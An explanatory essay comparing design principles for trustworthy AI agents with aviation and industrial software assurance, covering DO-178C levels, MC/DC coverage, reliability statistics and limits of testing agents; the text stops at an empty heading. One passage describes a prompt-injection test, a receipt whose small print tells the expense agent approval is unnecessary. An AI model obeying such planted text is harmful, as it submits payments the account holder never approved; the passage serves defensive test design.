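# Design Principles for Trustworthy Autonomous AI Agents, Compared with Conventional Software Assurance

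## What an autonomous agent is, and what it means to trust one

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its situation, deciding what to do and acting through tools, with limited human direction. For example, an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip will read photographs of them, identify the vendor and amount on each, and submit the claims through the company's accounting system. It decides the order and details of these steps as it goes, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Most recent agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text that can also write commands to operate other software. Research on whether autonomous agents deserve trust predates these models, and much of it developed through work on driverless cars, drones and inspection robots, under the name "autonomous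 systems".

People came to rely on aircraft software and industrial controllers through decades of testing, proof, standards and certification. Those methods work best when engineers can specify in advance what the system should do. An agent works out many of its steps only while it runs, so how much those methods apply to agents is an open question. People who build and study agents have proposed design principles for them, including explainability, adaptability, collaboration, resilience and ethics-by-design.

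### The loop, and the parts that run it

Nearly all agents share one cycle, which *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides into four steps. The agent observes its environment, including the result of its last action. It reasons about what to do next. It acts by issuing a command, calling a tool or messaging another agent. Then it updates its memory with what happened. The cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met.

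The receipts example comes from *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Partway through the task, the agent observes something new: the accounting system has flagged a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know what the cap is or what other rules might apply, so it asks the user whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. With permission, it reads the policy and revises its plan. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions and tool results in one run. No programmer wrote the step of consulting the policy into this trajectory, and a run with a hotel charge within the cap would not include it.

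The agent has to keep what it learned about the cap in some form of memory. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos et al., 2026) distinguishes working memory (the text the model is currently working from), episodic memory (past experiences), semantic memory (facts) and procedural memory (skills and plans). During the run, the cap is in working memory. If the agent also stores it in semantic memory, it may still apply the figure next year, after the company has changed it.

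Three parts do the work. The model makes the decisions. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, holds the memory and passes on tool calls. The tools are the services the agent can use, such as email, a calendar or the accounting system. Anthropic adds the environment, meaning where the agent runs and which files, websites and systems it can reach. (Usage varies: Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the tools as part of the harness.)

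The division matters for assurance because the parts call for different evidence. A harness rule that blocks any submission the user hasn't confirmed is a small piece of conventional code, and an engineer can test it as such. The model's judgement that a receipt shows a client dinner and not a birthday party isn't written in lines of code that an engineer can inspect. Good evidence about the model is also not enough to establish that the whole agent is trustworthy, since, as Anthropic points out, an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

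The loop also creates problems that a single model answer does not. Al-Refai and colleagues note that errors can accumulate across iterations and that some actions have irreversible effects. If the agent misreads an amount in the second step, the wrong figure goes on the claim in the fourth, and the wrong sum is paid into someone's account in the sixth.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines trust as a belief that an entity meets certain expectations and can be relied upon (Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, 2022). People can hold that belief about a system that does not merit it. A system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on for a stated task and setting, and the guide requires enough evidence to support that claim.

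People's trust in a system does not always match its trustworthiness. Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, observe that people may trust an untrustworthy system, and may also refuse to trust a trustworthy one if its behaviour is opaque to them. A company that over-trusts its expense agent pays false claims, while one that under-trusts it has staff recheck every receipt, so the agent saves no time. As *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes, automation research has long treated appropriate reliance as the goal, so an increase in users' trust is an improvement only if the system merits it.

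Some definitions blur the line between being trusted and being trustworthy. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) defines a trustworthiness quality as a system property that "promotes reliance or enables adoption" in the view of the system's stakeholders. Read literally, that would include a soothing voice or a confident tone. The paper's assessment method is stricter because it measures the system objectively against a set of standards, and assurance engineers need that stricter sense.

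Trust in an agent also applies only to "a stated task and setting". Ross and colleagues warn that an element that is trustworthy under one set of requirements and assumptions may not be under another, and that reusing a system in a new environment can invalidate the assumptions behind the original judgement. This happens easily with agents. If the receipts agent gains access to the payroll system, it is a different agent for assurance purposes, even though its model hasn't changed.

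Researchers disagree about whether trustworthiness depends only on behaviour. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that it also includes cognitive properties, which depend on how an agent uses its knowledge to make decisions. Suppose two expense agents reject the same fraudulent receipt, one because its date falls before the trip and the other because claims from that restaurant usually fail. They have behaved identically so far, but they will reach different decisions on the next honest claim from the same restaurant. An agent's reasons are hard to establish, and Sifakis concedes that institutions have published many requirements about cognitive properties without the engineering methods to validate them. Evidence about those reasons would probably be useful in practice for predicting what an agent will do in untested situations. If it cannot support such predictions,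 it adds little to a good record of behaviour.

Trust can also depend on things outside the agent. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) reviews the work of the computer scientist Michael Winikoff, who proposed three prerequisites for trusting an autonomous system: a social framework for recourse, an ability to explain decisions that harm the user, and verification and validation of key behaviour. Testing cannot provide recourse. If the agent files a false claim in an employee's name, the employee needs someone to appeal to.

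### The vocabulary of assurance

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has the properties people claim for it. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), bases this idea on claims and the argument and evidence that support them. An assurance case is a document, or structured set of documents, that links a top claim such as "this agent will not pay an unapproved invoice" to the claims and evidence that support it.

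Verification and validation are two ways of producing that evidence. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that it does what its users and setting require, including whether the specification was right. The receipts agent passes verification if it rejects every hotel charge above the nightly cap, as its specification requires. It still fails validation if the company waives the cap for conference hotels, because it is rejecting legitimate claims.

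Both activities change somewhat when an agent produces the work. Aleti and colleagues want verification to also check whether the agent's planning and tool use were appropriate, and whether the agent represents its own uncertainty accurately, which they call epistemic verification. A correct expense report based on a guessed exchange rate would pass an output check but fail both of these.

Certification is a formal decision by an authority or accredited body that a system, process or organisation meets a stated standard. It is no more reliable than the standard and the evidence behind it, and certifying an organisation's management process does not certify any particular agent.

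An integrity level is a grade, based on how severe a failure could be, that determines how much evidence a developer must produce. A system's operational design domain is the conditions under which it is meant to work and for which its evidence holds. For the receipts agent, that might be claims from one company, in two languages, below a certain amount. A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks the system while it is in use and can block an action or trigger a safe fallback.

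### What a design principle is

A principle is a rule for making design choices. Ross and colleagues give 30 of them for secure systems, each stated in a sentence. Mediated Access, for example, reads: "All access to and operations on system elements are mediated." This means nothing in the system can use anything else without first passing a permission check.

A principle differs from three things that often travel under the same name. A quality is a characteristic that a system has to some degree, such as security. A capability is something the system can do, such as submitting an expense claim. A testable requirement states a condition that a particular system either meets or fails. For the receipts agent, Mediated Access might yield this one:

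> The harness shall forward a submit-expense call to the accounting system only if the session log contains the account holder's approval, less than ten minutes old, for that vendor and amount.

A tester can now try to break it by making calls with no approval, an expired approval, or an altered amount, and by supplying a receipt with a note to the agent in the small print that approval is unnecessary. The last attack is an example of prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's inputs that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. If the harness forwards any of these calls, the system fails the test.

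Turning the principle into a requirement narrows it, though, from all access to one call. An agent that also has a web browser could fill in the company's online expense form without making the call, which would meet the requirement but violate the principle. This is a reason to keep referring to the principle after writing the requirements.

That example was easy because the rule is in the harness. "Ask the user when the instructions are ambiguous" depends on the model's judgement, so a requirement for it needs a defined set of ambiguous cases and an acceptable rate of failure. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. This is encouraging, but the frequency of pauses doesn't establish that Claude paused at the right moments.

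Even a quality that sounds vague, such as transparency, can be made testable with enough work. Chance and colleagues describe IEEE P7001, a standard that defines measurable levels of transparency for five groups of stakeholders. An assessor can use these levels to rate an existing system, or a buyer can specify a required level before a system is built.

### The published lists

Few papers keep these categories apart. *ADEPTS* (2025) offers six "principles" for agent design but describes them as aiming to capture capabilities. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of 30 researchers and practitioners, does separate qualities from capabilities. It takes its eight capabilities from LENS, an evaluation framework that rates how far a system exhibits each one, and adds seven qualities to the established quality model for conventional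 software, which already includes safety and security. *Toward Agentic Software Engineering Beyond Code* (Hoda, 2025) proposes a set of values under the acronym CRAFT. The developer's list in the table comes from Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025).

| List | What the items are | Items |
|---|---|---|
| LENS, in Farrell and colleagues | Capabilities of a system | Configurability, adaptability, dependability, autonomy, interaction, perception, cognitive ability, explainability |
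| Added qualities, in Farrell and colleagues | Qualities of a system | Privacy, robustness, trustworthiness, sustainability, ethics/responsibility/accountability, social and cultural norms, transparency |
| Al-Refai and colleagues | Dimensions for judging an agent | Safety and constraint satisfaction, robustness and reliability, transparency and interpretability, accountability and auditability, privacy and security |
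| Chance and colleagues | Categories of quality | Functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability, ethical |
| CRAFT, in Hoda | Values for a discipline | Comprehensive, responsible, adaptive, foundational, translational |
| Anthropic | Commitments of a developer | Human control, transparency, alignment with human values, privacy, security |

The lists agree less than they seem to, because they use the same words in different senses. "Adaptive" in Hoda means that researchers should keep up with new AI models and report their social effects, whereas adaptability in LENS is a system's ability to adjust to new conditions. Farrell and colleagues list trustworthiness as one of seven qualities, while Al-Refai and colleagues make it their whole subject. They define it in terms of resilience, so an agent deserves trust to the extent that it can foresee trouble,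 keep working through it, recover and adjust, all while staying within acceptable operating limits. The workshop report lists transparency as a quality and explainability as a capability, though its contributors admit that neither term has a universally accepted definition.

Other lists of principles reflect the concerns of the people who wrote them. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 14 principles, all about the relationship between a person and an agent, from first contact to when things go wrong. *Robust, Observable, and Evolvable Agentic Systems Engineering* (2025) has only the three named in its title. Each addresses a common failure of hastily built agents: loss of control, poor visibility and an inability to learn from experience.

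### Why these five

Explainability, adaptability, collaboration, resilience and ethics-by-design are one defensible selection of principles, though others could be defended too. A literature review in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) lists similar properties, including explainability, adaptability, communication between agents, ethical decision-making and resilience. The stronger reason for choosing these five is that each concerns a way an agent differs from software whose behaviour its engineers fixed before release, and conventional assurance already has a method to compare with each.

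Most of the five principles only name qualities, so they must be restated as rules before they can guide a design. Explainability means building the agent so that people can find out what it did and why. Adaptability means letting it change with its circumstances while keeping the changes under control. Collaboration means designing it to share work with people and other agents. Resilience means expecting faults, attacks and the agent's own errors, limiting the harm and recovering. Ethics-by-design is already a rule about method, under which developers settle ethical questions while they choose the agent's purpose, requirements and limits, rather than waiting for complaints.

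Security, accountability and human control are prominent in the table but are not among the five headings. Security falls mainly under resilience, since prompt injection and stolen credentials are disturbances that an agent has to withstand. Privacy, which the lists often pair with security, belongs more with ethics-by-design. Accountability spans more than one heading. Al-Refai and colleagues describe it as the means to reconstruct actions and assign them to someone responsible. Reconstruction needs the kind of record that explainability calls for, while deciding who answers for the outcome is an ethical and institutional choice. Human control belongs to collaboration, which requires deciding when the agent asks, who can stop it and what a person sees before approving.

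Correctness is also absent from the five, in this case because it is a precondition for all of them. Aleti and colleagues call technical quality foundational and say that an agent that is frequently wrong or inconsistent cannot count as trustworthy. An agent that makes a wrong payment has still failed, even if it explains the payment clearly.

A list of properties also does not settle what to do when those properties conflict. An agent that stops at every question keeps its user in control but gives up most of the autonomy that made it useful. An agent that keeps learning after approval may serve its users better each month while the evidence behind its approval describes it less accurately. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* argues that a property list does not set priorities on its own, because priorities depend on the deployment. A coding agent confined to a disposable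 copy of a project can adapt freely, since the worst outcome is a deleted copy. If the same agent had permission to change a hospital's live prescription system, its designers would have to put control of change and safe recovery well ahead of convenience.

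## How conventional software is assured and certified

Conventional assurance starts from how much harm a failure could do, which is greater for a hospital's live prescription system than for a disposable copy of a coding project. Engineers work out what a failure could cause, grade the software by the worst case, and produce evidence in proportion to the grade. Aviation authorities approve software for civil aircraft mainly through a version of this method set out in a guidance document called DO-178C. RTCA, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed the document in 2011, as the latest in a series that began in 1982.

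### From hazard to approval

For example, a manufacturer might want software to decide when an aircraft's thrust reverser may open. The reverser turns the engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing.

Assuring aircraft software begins with a hazard analysis of the whole aircraft. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that analysts must consider malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function, which is often the least serious. For example, a pilot can still brake if a thrust reverser fails to open after touchdown, but a reverser that opens at cruising height could bring the aircraft down. DO-178C leaves this analysis to a separate safety process, and the US regulator, the FAA, gives guidance on that process in *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

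The analysis yields an integrity level, which DO-178C calls a software level. The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew less able to fly the aircraft | 69 | Decision |
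| C | Major: a much smaller safety margin or much heavier crew workload | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, or a routine change of flight plan | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

The reverser software is Level A. The assurance work that follows depends on that level being correct. *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), points out that critical errors are more likely to go undetected if software that belongs at Level A is treated as Level D.

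The developers then write the requirements. The main one for the reverser might be:

> The software shall permit the reverser to open if, and only if, the pilot has selected reverse thrust and either the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning.

The developers refine the high-level requirements into low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from, and write the code. They keep records that trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing backward reveals code that meets no requirement. Some requirements emerge only during design, such as how often to read the wheel sensors. The developers must show these "derived" requirements to the safety assessors, because a sensible programming choice can create a hazard that the original analysis missed.

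Testers write tests from the requirements, covering abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check each requirement or piece of code. This rule of independence applies to about 30 objectives at Level A and fewer than ten at Level C. Configuration control gives every requirement, source file, test and result an identified version, so that the test results apply to the version of the program that will fly and not an earlier one.

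Finally, the certification authority decides whether to grant approval. The developers agree on a plan with it early in the project and, at the end, submit a summary of what they accomplished. The FAA approves software only as part of a specific product. Holloway and Graydon consider this wise, because whether the evidence is adequate depends on the details of the project.

All of this verifies that the software meets its requirements, but software that meets flawed requirements can still be unsafe. For example, an aircraft may touch down so lightly on a flooded runway that the gear registers no weight and the wheels skim over the water without turning. Software that meets the requirement will then keep the reverser shut just when the pilot needs it. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, the same two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, cite some evidence that defects in requirements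 are a bigger problem than defects in implementation.

### Measuring how much the tests cover

Tests can check every requirement and still leave parts of the code untried. Coverage measures how much of the code those tests exercise. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, stress that testers should not write tests from the code to raise coverage. Testers who do this tend to treat the program's actual output as correct, and their tests can't reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot. When coverage analysis finds an unexercised line, the developers have to work out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing or the line shouldn't be there.

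Statement coverage means that every statement runs at least once. Decision coverage means that every decision comes out true at least once and false at least once. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The reverser's decision has three conditions: (weight on gear *or* wheels spinning) *and* reverse selected. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, achieve decision coverage. But suppose the programmer typed "or" in place of "and". The faulty program would open the reverser in flight whenever the pilot selected reverse, and it would pass both tests. MC/DC needs at least four. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements* gives a suitable set for a decision of this form:

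| Test | Weight on gear | Wheels spinning | Reverse selected | Reverser may open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 4 differ only in whether there is weight on the gear, and they have different outcomes. Tests 1 and 2 do the same for whether the wheels are turning, and tests 2 and 3 for the pilot's selection. The faulty program fails test 1 because it opens the reverser when there is no weight on the gear and the wheels are still.

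A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ for every combination. The difference is small for three conditions, at four tests instead of eight, but some decisions are much larger. Hayhurst and colleagues report that in the code of five units from Level A systems, more than four-fifths of the logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at a hundred tests a second would take nearly 22 years. In a survey reported in Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, many aviation developers nevertheless called MC/DC difficult to meet and its cost exorbitant.

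### Where formal proof fits

A formal proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, whereas testing only samples them. Engineers state a property, such as "the reverser never opens while the gear carries no weight and the wheels are still", in mathematical notation and derive it from a formal description of the program, usually with a software tool. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe two main uses. Engineers can prove that a design has a property, for instance that its modules can never become stuck waiting for each other. They can also prove that successive stages of development agree, from the formal specification down to the code. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can use such proofs as verification evidence alongside testing.

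Proofs can contain mistakes, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem. They considered the gap between the formal description and the real world more fundamental. For example, a proof about the reverser assumes that the weight sensor reports the weight correctly. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which engineers formalised requirements for a robotic arm that grasps space debris, checked them with a proof tool, and ran monitors in simulation and on a physical test rig. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the hardware.

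### Failure rates in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, such as a controller that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure rises. It has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, each with a limit on dangerous failures. For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 1 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Each further level cuts the allowance tenfold, so SIL 4 allows fewer than one per 100 million hours. For a function that acts only on rare occasions, the probability of failure each time it is needed must be below one in ten at SIL 1 and below one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

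ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Its levels run from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D, and depend on how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. For ASIL D, the target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The standard also requires a safety case, an assurance case about safety. Its hazard analysis covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic items. A separate standard on the safety of the intended functionality covers functions that work as designed but not well enough.

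These rates are easy to misread when applied to software. Engineers can estimate how often a chip will fail and combine such estimates across a system. They can't look up a software failure rate in a table of components, because software fails when an input reaches a mistake that was there from the start, not because it wears out. For software, both standards therefore mostly translate the level into a graded list of recommended techniques. Aviation has a similar division. Rapita Systems, which supplies tools for testing aviation software, lists a failure rate of one in a billion beside Level A, but that figure comes from a requirement on aircraft systems that excludes software faults, as Littlewood and Strigini note.

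### Evidence about the product and about the process

Product evidence comes from examining the software itself, for example by running the finished program or proving something about its code. Process evidence is about how people made the software, and includes plans, review records and configuration logs. A program with perfect review records can still have a serious fault, and a sloppy team can produce a good program by luck.

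Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C's objectives separate fairly cleanly into a main argument about the software and a supporting argument about confidence. At Level D, the main argument is that the high-level requirements properly refine the system's requirements and that the program satisfies them. The supporting argument rests on adequate planning, verification, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the authority. The objectives added between Level B and Level A, including MC/DC, all raise confidence in the main argument without adding to it. Coverage is a borderline case because it is measured by running the software but describes how thoroughly people tested it.

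None of the objectives measures how often the software fails. Measuring that directly seems the obvious remedy, and it works up to a point.

### What failure-free testing can show

Suppose a program has a probability *p* of failing in any one trial, and testers run *n* independent trials. The probability that all of them succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

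(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Three hundred failure-free trials therefore support an upper bound of about 1% on the probability of failure per trial. A program with a higher failure probability would have had at least a 95% chance of failing at least once in those trials. The rule assumes that the trials represent real use, that testers recognise every failure and that nobody changes the program during testing. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. If the developers then repair the fault, the count should strictly start again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

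For software in continuous use, hours take the place of trials, and *t* failure-free hours support a bound of about 3/*t* failures per hour.

| Target | Failure-free hours needed | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1: one failure in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2: one in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3: one in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
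| SIL 4: one in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| Aviation: one in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The aviation target is out of reach, but it isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, counting only one of the critical systems on board.

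Other calculations give similar results. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that, for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer updates an earlier belief in light of evidence. By their reasoning, an observer with no earlier belief who sees 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds that the next 1,000 will also be free of failure.

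As a shortcut, engineers can chart how a program's reliability improves as they remove faults, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which debugging had cut one program's failure probability from 98% per input to under 0.1%. On the fitted trend, the programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

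Redundancy works well for hardware, and it can also improve software reliability, for example by having separate teams write three versions of a program and taking the majority output. If each version failed once in a million inputs, and the failures were independent, a majority would fail together only about three times in a trillion. In practice, separate teams often make mistakes on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Multiplying the individual failure rates therefore doesn't show how much voting improves reliability.

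Faster testing is more promising for some systems than for others. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system would gain nothing, because it already takes ten or more inputs a second. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that the main doubts were now whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether test results were checked correctly.

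Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a figure, and developers who only follow them may miss opportunities to reduce risk. This seems right for modest targets, because a thousand machines can support a SIL 2 claim in four months. A developer who could collect that evidence has little excuse for relying on process alone.

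### How much the process evidence is worth

For the strictest targets, confidence has to rest heavily on the development process. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has produced an ultra-reliable program in every one of *n* projects, and there is no other evidence, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next program still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats all the projects as alike and assumes that the earlier programs are known to be ultra-reliable.

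In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that the graded practices in standards such as IEC 61508 improve the chances of success. They called it astonishing that users of the standard had not agreed on what a developer may claim about a system's dependability after following the practices for a given SIL. In their view, good practice is evidence that a program may contain no faults, but not that it fails at a particular low rate. The table of SILs above can therefore mislead readers into thinking that using the listed techniques is enough to achieve the number beside them.

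The reasoning behind DO-178C is also hard to recover. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no explanation, in either the guidance or its explanatory companion, of why a set of objectives was sufficient. The committee that wrote the guidance had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but its members agreed little on the specific reasons for them, and even less on why a given objective belonged at a given level.

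Aviation software has an excellent safety record, which defenders of the standards can cite. Graydon and Holloway accept the record but question whether the standards caused it, since developers careful enough to conform might have built safe software anyway. Several participants in the workshop behind their paper thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software even without the standards. A standard could still help by keeping out incompetent firms or by giving certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design. Certifiers have sometimes acknowledged the limits of their evidence. *Design for Validation* quotes an official of the British Civil Aviation Authority, which had certified the Airbus A320, conceding that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

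The record is good evidence that the arrangement as a whole works for software similar to that already used in aircraft. It is much weaker evidence about which parts contribute to that success, and therefore about which parts an engineer could drop or replace for a new kind of system. Graydon and Holloway warn that a standard might work better for past systems than for new ones with more complex functions or more autonomy.

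### The quality model

Safety standards cover only some of what people want from software. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010:2023 defines general terms for describing product quality, but it does not set integrity levels or require evidence. Its nine characteristics are functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. The standard divides each of these into narrower characteristics.

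Of the five principles for agents, resilience has the closest counterpart in the model. Reliability includes fault tolerance and recoverability, security includes resistance to attack, and safety includes failing safely. The model also lists adaptability, as part of flexibility, but there it means that a product can be fitted to new hardware or conditions of use, not that an agent can revise its own behaviour after approval. Collaboration overlaps with interaction capability, which concerns how people operate a product, and with interoperability, which concerns how products exchange information. Neither covers how much of a task to hand over or when the product should stop and ask.

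Explainability has only partial matches among the nine characteristics. Security includes accountability, which means tracing an action to whoever took it, and maintainability includes analysability, which means how easily engineers can diagnose a fault. A log of every payment would help with both, but it would not explain why an agent rejected a particular receipt. Ethics-by-design has almost no counterpart. Safety covers harm to life, health, property and the environment, and interaction capability includes usability by people of different backgrounds. But an expense agent could do well on all nine characteristics while requiring stricter proof from junior staff than from their managers.

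## Whether conventional testing can establish how an agent behaves

Developers of conventional software gather much of their evidence before release, by running the program and checking the results. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, argue that such tests cover only part of what people need to know before they rely on an agent. The step from "it passed its tests" to "it will behave acceptably in use" rests on five assumptions:

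- Repeating a test gives the same result (determinacy).
- Sound parts make a sound whole (decomposition).
- Engineers can state what counts as correct (specification).
- A test setting can stand in for the real one (environment).
- A system that was correct at release stays correct (time).

Mirto and colleagues call an agent's departure from each assumption a mismatch. Ordinary software also departs from the assumptions somewhat, so the case against testing agents this way depends on how much further agents depart from them.

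They also change what a test has to examine. Write *s* for the situation at a given step, *a* for the agent's action and *m* for the record of that step, such as which tool the agent called and when. A run is then a trajectory:

τ = ((*s*₀, *a*₀, *m*₀), (*s*₁, *a*₁, *m*₁), …, (*s*_T, *a*_T, *m*_T))

A test of the final result does not check most of this sequence. Two runs of the receipts agent could end with the same correct claim even if, in one of them, the agent emailed the receipts to the wrong colleague.

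### Determinacy

A tester who repeats a conventional test expects the same result, or one that differs predictably. But an agent can take different paths from the same starting point, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and each step depends on what the tools return. Mirto and colleagues describe a code-repair agent that searches an index, runs a program that flags suspicious code, and sometimes hands work to a test runner. The same defect report can lead to a different sequence of tools each time, so the tester has no single correct sequence to check against.

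Concurrent software has this problem too. Parts of a program that run at the same time can finish in different orders, and testers have long had to look for faults that appear only in some of them. Statistical testing also doesn't require a program to be deterministic. The 1% bound from 300 failure-free trials holds even if the program behaves randomly, as long as the trials represent real use. Researchers can measure the variation between runs, which therefore makes testing more work but not impossible.

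The number of possible paths is a bigger obstacle. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and checking them all at a million per second would take about three million years. Testing a sample will find the common failures, but it can easily miss a rare and disastrous one.

### Decomposition

Engineers test the parts of a system, then how they fit together, and use both results to support a claim about the whole. With an agent, the parts can all work while the trajectory, the sequence of steps the agent takes, goes wrong. Suppose a clinical agent searches a patient's record, finds a genuine laboratory result, draws a reasonable conclusion from it and sends a recommendation to the ward. If the result is a week old and a newer one exists, the recommendation may be dangerous. Mirto and colleagues cite stale laboratory data as an example of such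 a failure, but acknowledge that evidence about whole trajectories from deployed clinical agents is scarce.

Aircraft assurance starts with hazards to the whole aircraft because careful engineers have never assumed that sound parts guarantee a sound system. Mirto and colleagues concede that their list describes a simplified form of testing that focuses on components. A developer can also test an agent end to end.

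The difficulty of testing an agent's parts separately mainly makes testing less efficient and failures harder to diagnose. If a tester deliberately makes a tool return an error, the effects may spread through the agent's plan, its memory and the person it consults, and the tester may be unable to attribute the outcome to any one part. Decomposition is therefore the least convincing of the five mismatches as an argument against testing, but it is a good reason to test more of the system at once.

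### Specification

A test needs a way to tell a right result from a wrong one, which is easy for a requirement like "the reverser stays shut in flight" but hard for "escalate appropriately". Mirto and colleagues consider a triage agent that refers high-risk cases to a clinician and closes low-risk cases itself. If it refers too few cases, patients who needed a clinician never see one, and if it refers too many, the interruptions can make human oversight ineffective. Engineers can choose a referral threshold and test it, but the right threshold may depend on how many clinicians are on duty and their other work.

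*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have known for decades that written requirements are incomplete. It distinguishes the gap between what people want and what the requirements state from the gap between test conditions and the real world. It argues that in an open, changing world, nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed, whether a person or an agent wrote the software. But coding agents make both gaps a bigger problem, because they try solutions far faster than people do and often lack the background knowledge that experienced developers use to fill in missing requirements. A company may also discover a requirement late, for instance when an agent pays its first four-figure refund and someone realises that a person should have approved it.

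Formal proof does not remove this difficulty, even though AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. Verifying the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem in which a Claude agent writes proofs that open-source libraries will not crash when run by their existing test programs. The project covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

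Each proof covers only the statement the agent proved. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data in chunks and a test program that reads only once. The proof holds for every input up to 64 megabytes, but if another program asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte input, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. They conclude that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove rather than how to prove it. For the triage agent, that means defining "appropriately" exactly.

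### Environment

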